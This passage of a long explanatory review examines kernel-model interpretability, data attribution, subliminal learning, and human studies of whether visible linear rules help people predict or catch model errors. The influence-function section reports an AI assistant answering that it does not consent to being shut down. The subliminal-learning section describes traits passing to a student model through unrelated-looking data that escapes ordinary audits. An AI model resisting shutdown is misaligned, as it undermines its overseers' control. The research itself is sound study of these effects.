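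Four more training runs showed the same general pattern, but some matches were weaker. In a run that reached only 67 per cent test accuracy, the final layer's overlap with the sum waves was 4.36 out of 8. The final layer's result is also little evidence that the tangent kernel has special value. Lin's formulas show that this layer's kernel is just the inner product of the activations that enter it, so analysing the activations alone should find much the same patterns.

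For a more realistic test, Lin ran Gemma-3-270M, a small 18-layer language model from Google, on 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin computed the top 25 kernel directions at each layer and checked whether any of them indicated what kind of word the model would predict next, such as a noun or a past-tense verb. As a baseline, Lin used the top 25 PCA directions of the activations at each layer.

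The score was the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For nouns, the best kernel direction scored 0.994 and the best PCA direction 0.964. For determiners such as "the" and "my", the scores were 0.758 and 0.717. The kernel directions scored higher on 13 of the 14 grammatical properties, all except words in the third person. In three further draws of the dataset, they scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons.

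The margins over PCA are mostly small, and Lin used grammatical labels to choose the best direction out of 450. This tests whether a direction for a known concept exists, which is easier than working out what an unlabelled direction represents. Lin also tried the harder task on a few directions by reading the passages with the highest scores. For one direction, all 20 top passages broke off just before an infinitive, often after words such as "started to" or "didn't want to". Lin chose these examples because they were especially clear, so we can't infer from them how many of the other directions a person could name.

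The evidence is also only correlational, as Lin acknowledges. Nobody has shown that changing the model along one of these directions would change its grammar.

### Kernels that adapt

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to make kernel models learn features without a neural network. Their recursive feature machine first fits an ordinary kernel model. It then measures how strongly the predictions respond to each input, rescales the inputs to give the influential ones more weight, and fits the model again.

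To measure influence, the method takes the gradient of the prediction with respect to the inputs at each training example and multiplies every pair of its entries to form a table. The average of these tables over the examples is called the average gradient outer product. Suppose there are two inputs, and the gradient is (3, 1) at half the training examples and (3, −1) at the other half. The average table is [[9, 0], [0, 1]], and its square root is [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. If the original kernel depended on the squared distance between inputs, the new one gives squared differences in the first input three times the weight of those in the second.

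This avoids the rotation problem, because the table records how the output responds to the inputs, not how the model represents them. In the yellow paper example, changing the colour leaves the output at 2s whichever list of features we use. The table's rows also correspond to inputs, which often have names.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same table to find a mistaken feature in a neural network. The network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.79 per cent accuracy, but according to the table it relied on the eyes. To check, the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 per cent. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22 per cent, to slightly above chance. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture of the feature, because the researchers changed the supposed feature and measured the effect.

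In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained recursive feature machines on arithmetic modulo 61. The kernel model fitted its training data perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then jumped to 100 per cent. Over the same rounds, a striped pattern gradually formed in the table of input influences. To check that the stripes mattered, the researchers trained ordinary kernel models on inputs transformed by random striped tables, and these models learned the arithmetic easily.

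Anyone can see the stripes for addition, but the table for multiplication looks disordered until someone sorts its rows and columns by discrete logarithm, listing the numbers as successive powers of 2. This ordering turns multiplication into addition, so the stripes appear. A person who didn't know to reorder the table might have concluded that the model had learned nothing intelligible.

Tables are easier to read because each column already has a meaning. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to tables, and the adapted version outperformed 31 other methods on 100 regression datasets. It identified longitude as the most important input for predicting California house prices, and elevation as one of the most important for predicting the type of tree in a forest. For breast cancer, it identified the number of concave points in images of biopsied cells, which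 doctors already associate with malignancy.

A single table can hide how the inputs work together. Beaglehole and colleagues give an example in which the right answer depends on three inputs when a seventh is positive and on three others when it is not. One table lists all seven as important. Their method separates the two cases by splitting the data into groups and making a table for each. They judged the features in their tests to be sensible, but say that researchers still need to compare the approach with other interpretability methods. A large entry for longitude also doesn't show why longitude matters. The researchers supplied the explanation that homes near the coast cost more.

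*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) also applies recursive feature machines to the internal activations of language models. The training labels record how strongly a chosen concept is present, and the leading directions of the table are used to detect the concept or steer the model. Because a person supplied the concept, we know what such a direction is meant to represent, but the method can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label.

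How far we can trust such a table depends partly on the amount of data. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear version of the method on idealised data. They proved that in every round the table's distance from its infinite-data version is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve the error.

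When the kernel adapts, the labels help determine it, so the label weights are no longer fixed in advance. The simple certificate based on sorting the labels by their contributions then doesn't apply.

For some tasks, a person may be able to read the influential inputs without this drawback. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) considers targets that depend on only a few input directions. An ordinary kernel model fitted once captures mainly the simpler part of such a target, but its influence table already identifies the relevant directions. Someone could therefore compute the table for a fixed-kernel model to see which directions affect the output, while leaving the kernel unchanged and keeping the label weights. Each direction could still be a mixture of hundreds of pixels.

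## Can a person understand its predictions from the training examples behind them?

A person who can't interpret a model's features, such as cos(ω·x) for a random direction ω, may still be able to interpret its training examples, such as a picture of a handwritten 3. With squared loss, a fixed-kernel model's output is the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its label weight, so we could explain an image's score by listing the training images with their weights. The list works as an explanation only if a few images account for most of the score and a person can see why those images contribute so much.

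### What one training example contributes

Even with two training examples, "contribution" can mean several things. In the first section's example, the training points have labels 1 and −1, and the model predicts 0.4 for the new input.

| Meaning of "contribution" | First example (label 1) | Second example (label −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times similarity | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Label times label weight | 0.667 | −0.267 |
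| Prediction with the example minus prediction without it | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The contributions in each of the top two rows add up to 0.4. But the second example matters three quarters as much as the first in the top row, and only 40 per cent as much in the middle row.

The label weights show how a prediction would change if a label changed, but not how it would change if an example were removed, because removing an example changes the label weights of the others. In ridge regression, the effect of including an example equals its label weight times the difference between its label and the model's prediction for it from the other examples. With only the first example, the model predicts 0.5 for the second, whose label is −1, so the effect of including the second is 0.267 × (−1.5) = −0.4. If the model would predict an example's label correctly from the other examples, removing that example doesn't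 change the model's predictions, however large its label weight is.

### Why the list is long

With a ridge δ above zero, an example's coefficient is its remaining training error divided by δ, so it is zero only if the model reproduces the label exactly. This practically never happens with real data. Label weights are rarely zero either, because each one depends on the new input's similarity to all the training inputs. The list for the digit model therefore has 10,000 entries for every image.

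Many of these entries can cancel out. Suppose two training images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a new image has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to them. With no ridge, the label weights are 1.37 and −0.63. If both training images show a 3 and have the label 1, the model predicts 0.74. The second image lowers the prediction even though the new image resembles it, because the new image differs from the first in the direction away from the second, so the model extrapolates. But a person who saw a clear 3 listed as evidence against a 3 would probably think there was a bug.

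In an extreme case, cancellation leaves no short list of training images that explains the output. If every contribution in the digit model had a size of 0.01, with 5,035 positive and 4,965 negative, the output would be 0.7. Any 20 images could account for at most 0.2 of it, and there would be no reason to show one set of 20 positive contributors rather than another.

A support vector machine usually bases its predictions on fewer training examples than least squares does. Suppose the training inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the labels are −1 for the negative inputs and 1 for the positive ones, and the model has to be a multiple of x. Least squares gives 0.4x, and all four examples affect it. A support vector machine with a large C gives x, which puts the two inner examples exactly at the required margin. The outer two are beyond the margin, so their coefficients are zero. Removing them doesn't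 change the support vector machine, but it changes the least-squares rule from 0.4x to x.

The short list contains the examples near the boundary and those the model gets wrong. Someone who asked why the model recognised an ordinary 3 would see the strangest 3s in the training set and the 8s that look most like 3s. When C is small enough, as in the certified models of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, every training example has the same coefficient, so the list includes them all.

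Explanation by examples probably works best with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives all but the nearest training inputs a similarity close to zero. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, say that such kernel machines are interpretable because the closest examples are responsible for the output. However, the output of a narrow kernel also falls towards zero between training examples, so a kernel narrow enough to rely on only a few examples may be less accurate.

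### Domingos's claim about all trained networks

Networks that learn features have no fixed kernel, so the formula with label weights doesn't apply to them. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argued that we can still write their outputs as a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

Domingos's proof uses the equation for df(x)/dt from the first section, in a form that allows other loss functions. It holds for a differentiable model of any size trained by gradient descent with very small steps. For each training example, the proof adds up its pushes on the output for x over training. The final output is the initial output plus these totals. Domingos writes each total as a coefficient times a path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up along the path that the parameters took.

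Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that knowing this makes the weights much more interpretable. He also doubted that deep networks discover new representations, because their features are the gradients of a function that engineers chose beforehand.

The main objection is that the path kernel is not fixed. For example, the model w²x, with one training example at x = 1, has a tangent kernel of 4w² at that example. Suppose w starts at 1. If the label is 4, training moves w to 2 and the kernel grows from 4 to 16. If the label is 9, it grows to 36. The kernel depends on the labels, so nobody can compute it before training, and in general the output is no longer linear in the labels. The gradients also change as the network learns, which weakens Domingos's case against learned representations.

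In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient for all inputs, but Domingos notes that his coefficients change with the input x. Courtois and colleagues call this dependence "difficult to interpret". It also makes the form of the sum much less informative, because we can write almost any function f this way by giving one training example a coefficient of f(x) divided by its similarity to x and giving the others zero. The theorem is still informative because it derives Domingos's coefficients from the training history.

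In simple cases, the tangent kernel picks out sensible examples. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on a circle from points near its centre. The 100 training points that the kernel scored as most similar to an input were close to its 100 nearest neighbours. On a harder task, filling in the outline of a shape, a network reached almost 100 per cent accuracy but failed on shapes too different from its training data. They take this to support Domingos's view that networks interpolate between examples.

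However, they also designed a network for a one-dimensional version of the task, and it learned the correct algorithm. It made almost no errors on inputs with twice as many marked points as the training inputs. Domingos's theorem describes both this network and the one that failed, so it doesn't explain why only one could extrapolate.

### An exact sum that is still hard to read

Domingos's result is exact only when the training steps are infinitely small. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues derived a version for steps of ordinary size. Within each step, they hold the gradients of the training examples fixed, as gradient descent does, and average the gradient for the new input along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The output is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step.

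These combine into a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. Bell and colleagues achieve this for cross-entropy by treating the last operation, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The combined kernel still depends on the training path, so the network is still not a fixed-kernel model.

For a small network trained on three classes of artificial data, the sum matched the network's outputs to within rounding error. But the kernel values of individual training points did not follow their distance from the test point, and some points near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than the rest of their class. The researchers concluded that most contributions measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. A training image may therefore be on the list because it helped shape that representation,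 and a person might see no resemblance between it and the new image.

### Predicting what happens when examples are missing

Data attribution researchers study how a model's output would change if we left some examples out of training. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. It uses the slope and curvature of the training loss at the trained parameters, so it requires no retraining.

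In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the influence of training sequences on the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influences roughly followed a power law, so a few sequences had far more influence than most. But the total was spread over many sequences, so a person who read only the most influential few would see only part of what shaped the output.

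For large models, the most influential training examples can be informative. One test examined an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal wants its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took such results as evidence that models imitate similar behaviour in their training data when they play a role.

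They searched only a fraction of the training text and did not test how well their estimates matched the results of actually retraining the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. One reason they give is that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

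The usual test of attribution is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and record its output for a test example each time. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, so 1 means the predictions rank the subsets correctly and 0 means they are no better than chance.

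*TRAK* (2023), a well-known method, replaces the trained network with a linear approximation, and its developers acknowledge that it works only as well as this approximation fits. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the exact effect of a small change in each example's weighting by working backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of examples could change the outcome. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's score was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, its score was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

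MAGIC gives each training example one number and adds the numbers up, much as we add up label contributions in a fixed-kernel model. So a network that learns features can still respond almost linearly to small changes in its training set. The response becomes less linear with larger changes, and MAGIC's scores were lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20 per cent of the data. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to such changes, and each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

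*Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, reports a later replication of these results. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times, and the scores for MAGIC and for the method of Grosse and colleagues were similar to the published ones. Chance differences between training runs also affect the score when researchers don't fix the starting weights and data order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise.

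Adding up scores can still miss how examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The four groups are equally important, so a fair score gives each 0.25. Any pair therefore scores 0.5, but the model succeeds with groups 1 and 3 and fails with groups 1 and 2.

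Duplicates cause a related problem. If a training set contains 100 copies of an image, removing one hardly matters because the other 99 provide the same information. Each copy looks unimportant, although together they may determine the output. In tests with invented facts, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant text made attribution in language models less accurate. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead score whole subsets of the training data, using a kernel model built from the network's gradients. Their method favours varied examples over near-copies.

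A high linear datamodeling score means that a computer can forecast the result of retraining from a list of numbers, one for each training example. The score doesn't measure whether anyone understands that list, which has 50,000 numbers for a single CIFAR-10 photograph.

### Subliminal learning

In some cases, a person could read every training example and still not see why the model changed. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning; *Nature* published the work in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on these numbers, with no mention of cats. The student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues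 found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

They also proved a theorem about a simpler situation, in which teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that strengthens a trait. Its output for an unrelated input x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δ. The student then takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's output for x. With squared loss and learning rate η, its weights move by

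η(∇f(x)·Δ)∇f(x).

The inner product of this movement with Δ is η(∇f(x)·Δ)², which can't be negative because of the square. Moving even partly in the direction of Δ reduces the loss that the teacher was minimising, as long as the steps are small. The student therefore moves towards the trait or, if the inner product is zero, neither towards nor away from it. The proof holds whatever x is about.

Suppose the teacher and student each have two weights. The gradient of the score for "cat" is (1, 1), and the gradient of the output for a number prompt is (1, −0.5). The teacher's step of (0.1, 0.1) raises its cat score by 0.2 and its number output by 0.05. To match the number output, the student moves its weights by (0.04, −0.02), which raises its own cat score by 0.02. The kernel formula gives the same result. The two prompts have a similarity of 0.5, and the number prompt has a similarity of 1.25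 to itself, so the label weight is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Someone with the kernel can therefore calculate the shift in advance, but someone reading the data sees only a number 0.05 higher than it would have been. In a fixed-kernel model, the list of examples with their label weights correctly traces the higher cat score to the number prompt, but a person still can't see from it why numbers should affect that score.

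The proof requires the shared starting weights. If the student started from other weights, where the gradient for "cat" was (−1, 1), the same movement would lower its cat score by 0.06. The theorem guarantees only the direction of the change. With a number-prompt gradient of (1, −1), the trait would not transfer, and in other cases the effect could be too small to change any answer.

### Where the experiments go beyond the theorem

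The experiments with language models differ from the theorem's setting. The teacher usually has an instruction in its prompt instead of having taken a gradient step. The student learns from sampled text, over many steps, and usually with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the effect under different training conditions on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The effect appeared reliably with Adam and low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which trains small matrices to add to the original weights. It did not appear when the researchers trained all the weights. It also did not appear with plain gradient descent, even though the students fitted the data about equally well. The gradient descent result weakens the case for the theorem as an explanation, because plain gradient descent is the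 method the theorem describes. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since training may have pushed the students towards the trait too weakly to change their answers.

Researchers disagree about whether low-rank training is necessary. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) cites a LessWrong post claiming that the effect occurs at every rank, given a suitable learning rate and enough data.

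The theory also does not yet predict which traits will transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning of animal preferences in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In a task involving names, preferences for all nine animals transferred strongly. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100 per cent, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

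*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared teachers with 30 different colour preferences and found strong transfer between similar colours. The change in the student can therefore depend on the trait's meaning even when the training data appear unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that an ordinary audit of the training data would not catch the signal. Its experiments suggest an auditor might do better examining gradients. When researchers gave a teacher its trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the gradients of the resulting data correlated with that vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also reports a similar but weak signal after averaging over 1,024 prompts. In both cases the researchers already knew the teacher's trait, but an auditor who didn't would have to guess which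 traits to look for.

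## Do people foresee and catch errors better when they can see a linear rule?

A model is simulatable if a person can work through it in reasonable time. Researchers can test this by showing people a model, asking them to predict its output and counting how often they are right. They can also check whether people notice when the model is badly wrong. Several teams have run such tests with linear models, though with far fewer features than the digit model has.

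### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

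In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups used a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and two used a model with all eight features. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while the other saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. Both models gave the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary apartments, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it.

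For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows how far apart these numbers were on average for the ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Guess of the prediction vs the prediction | Own estimate vs the prediction | Own estimate vs actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
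| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output. With eight features, the people who saw all the weights guessed worst of the four groups. People followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's predictions were less accurate than the model alone.

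The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a large mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000, however implausible the layout. People who saw the weights corrected this overpricing less than people who didn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price better than people with one, and among those with a model, those who saw the weights did worse.

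The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first participants. The results were much the same.

### Why seeing the weights could hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible weights to help people catch mistakes. They suggested that the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see the weights had just worked out the model's inflated price and may have anchored on it. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would give a lower price and anchored on that.

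In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw any model. Seeing the model's weights then made no difference to how much they corrected its mistakes. This fits both explanations, since they had already looked at each layout and had their own first estimate in front of them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, helps to separate the explanations. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the model's output, so nobody started from their own inflated guess. People who saw the weights still corrected the model's mistakes less than people who didn't. But when a message on the screen pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

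This favours distraction over anchoring on one's own guess as the explanation. The researchers call this distraction information overload, but the model in this experiment had only two features, so even a little detail may draw attention away from an unusual case. They did not measure attention directly.

They suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, having users write down their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual inputs. A second model trained to detect such inputs would give the warning, so users would only have to act on the problem, not spot it themselves.

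### How much calculation people can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people calculate a model's answer step by step, whereas the apartment experiments measured how close people's guesses were. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic addition check and said they had made a full effort.

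Each person worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear rule that uses a curve to turn its total into a probability. The models had two to five inputs, labelled only with letters. For the logistic regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. They then said what the model would answer if one input changed slightly, without blanks for a new calculation. Every answer was yes or no, so a person guessing would be right half the time on each task and about a quarter of the time on both.

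| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Over a third of people got the wrong answer from a linear rule with at most five inputs, even with a worksheet. On the first input, the logistic regression was not significantly easier than the neural network. It was easier when people had to work out the effect of a change, a task on which their answers for the network were no better than guessing.

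Slack and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the arithmetic and logical operations a computer performs to run the model on an input. In one of their trees, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The other two types of model covered a narrower range of counts, and some people may not have understood the worksheets.

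People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. However, no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the networks' form, rather than their size, may have caused the difficulty. The digit model needs about 392 million multiplications for its features alone.

The kind of operation in a formula matters too. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online survey that they sent to university departments and posted on Reddit and Twitter. Each respondent got eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Four involved estimating a formula's output or picking out its graph, and the other four involved judging how a formula behaved as one variable changed, for example whether it could become negative.

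The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a rule that predicts the result as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5p − 3.4q − 4.5r.

Here s is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and p is the number of operations. Similarly, q is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as cosines, and r is the number of times one of these acts directly on the result of another.

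The formula 2x₁ + 3x₂ has two variables, two constants and three operations, so its score is 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. Adding a third term, 4x₃, lowers the score by 1.8. Taking the cosine of the original sum lowers it by 4.1, which is more than two extra weighted inputs would. A random feature such as cos(ω·x) has both a long sum and a cosine.

The rule explains only about half of the variation between groups of formulas, and all the formulas were short. For longer sums, the predicted score would fall below zero at about 45 weighted inputs, which is meaningless, so we can't use the rule to estimate how well people would handle the 784 pixels in one random feature. Virgolin and colleagues did not analyse experts separately, because they had too few respondents and an uneven spread of expertise.

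### Changing an answer and guessing it

Seeing a linear rule may help people change a model's answer more than it helps them guess it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a study of people working with a logistic regression that classified written reviews. Those who saw its weights guessed its answers correctly 2.3 percentage points more often than those who didn't, but the uncertainty interval ran from −2.1 to 6.7 points, so there may have been no improvement.

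The same people also edited reviews to make the model change its answer. During the training phase, the success rate was 29.3 percentage points higher among those who saw the weights. In the test phase, the difference was only 2.6 points and no longer clearly above zero.

Burrell's spam filter suggests a reason for the difference between the two tasks. Someone who sees a large weight on "dollar" knows which word to delete, but to guess whether an email counts as spam, they would have to add up the weights of all its words.

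### Showing examples instead of weights

Examples can help people foresee errors. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. People predicted this better when they saw the picture's nearest neighbours, the images most similar to it in the classifier's internal features. Some people also seemed to change their own view of what the picture showed. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) likewise reports better predictions when a procedure selected examples by how helpful they would be.

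Examples can also make a wrong answer look reasonable. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people judged the answers of a digit classifier. They rated its mistakes as more correct when they also saw examples, at 1.82 on average instead of 1.62. The researchers argue that the examples made the model look consistent, as if it had merely learned from mislabelled data.

*PCNN* (2023) reports a similar problem with photographs of birds. When all the examples come from the class the model chose, they resemble the photograph, and people often accept a wrong answer. In a study with 60 users, showing one example from each of several likely classes instead raised their accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

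*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares example-based and feature-based explanations. The AI system was right in 62.5 per cent of the cases used. With examples, people were more accurate on both tasks than either the system or people working alone. With feature-based explanations, they were not, and when the system was wrong, they did worse than without its help.

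None of these studies tested lists of label weights. Such a list can include a clear picture of a 3 that counts against the answer "3", so people might find it harder to understand than a few similar pictures.

### Recent studies with language models

A general explanation of how a system works may help people catch its errors, although a display of weights did not. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people with a limited understanding of AI writing assistants used one to write cover letters. The researchers told half of them how the assistant worked (a structural account) and the other half what it did (a functional account). Grammatical errors appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions that the first group accepted and 22 per cent of those that the second group accepted. The study was small and measured only one kind of error, and the participants did not have to predict what the assistant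 would write.

Much of the newer research on predicting model behaviour doesn't test people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. These models can make predictions without using the explanation they are given, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation would help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges, but it tests a model's verbal account of its own behaviour, not the effect of seeing the rule the model follows.

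### From eight features to a million

The experiments with linear rules tested legibility under easy conditions. The apartment model had at most eight features, all with familiar names, and anyone with a calculator could check its sum. Even so, going from two features to eight removed the benefit of seeing the weights. An unaided person is very unlikely to be able to predict the digit model's output by looking at a million weights on random features.

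This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments saw such a model. In practice, an engineer would show people a summary, such as a table of influential inputs or a short list of training images. Each kind would need its own test.

### Would experts with tools do better?

A defender of legibility could reply that lay people paid a dollar or two are the wrong people to test, because the people who need to understand a model are engineers with training, software and time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that data scientists or experts in the subject might behave differently from their participants.

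The researchers' own work gives the reply some support. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would put an unreasonable price on extra bathrooms, and they say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. The weights helped them foresee a whole class of bad prices, even though seeing the same weights made participants less likely to correct one. But the researchers were looking for a failure, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

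People with training and tools do not always catch a model's errors. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools on a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. One tool displays a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and the other estimates how much each input contributed to a more complicated model's prediction. The researchers had prepared six problems with the data or the model for participants to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

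On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Another saw the jump but dismissed it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but few people in either group voiced suspicion, and most thought the model was ready to use. More experienced data scientists were less in favour of using a suspicious model. People read the plots more accurately when the model was a sum of separate curves, which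 suggests that a simple additive form helps trained readers when the inputs have names.

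## Do the networks in use behave like fixed-kernel models?

The earlier forecasts and certificates hold exactly for models whose kernel never changes. They apply to an ordinary network only as far as it resembles such a model, which it could do in three ways. The kernel at the start of training might describe the finished network, or the kernel at the end might. Alternatively, pretraining might change the kernel a great deal while fine-tuning (further training that adapts a pretrained network to a task) hardly changes it. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, with different results.

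### The kernel at the start of training

The linearisation of a network at its starting weights is a fixed-kernel model, so we can train both on the same data and compare their errors. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for ResNet20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also trained the network normally for part of the run, then linearised it and continued training the linear version. Linearising after three or four passes through the data, instead of at the start, cut the error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes gave about the same error as normal training.

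The theory assumes very small training steps, so large steps might have caused the gap. Fort and colleagues tested this by switching to a very low learning rate instead of linearising. In the first few passes, the network still did better than its linearisation, so step size was not the only cause.

The gap also depends on the amount of data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network to tell dogs from horses and measured how fast its error fell as they added images. The error was roughly proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the number of images. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the empirical NTK at the start of training. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as many images for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and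 42 times for the empirical one.

Networks approach the infinite-width kernel limit as they get wider, but networks of ordinary width are far from it. With the training set held at 1,000 photographs of house numbers, Vyas and colleagues widened a network up to 4,096 channels. Its error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

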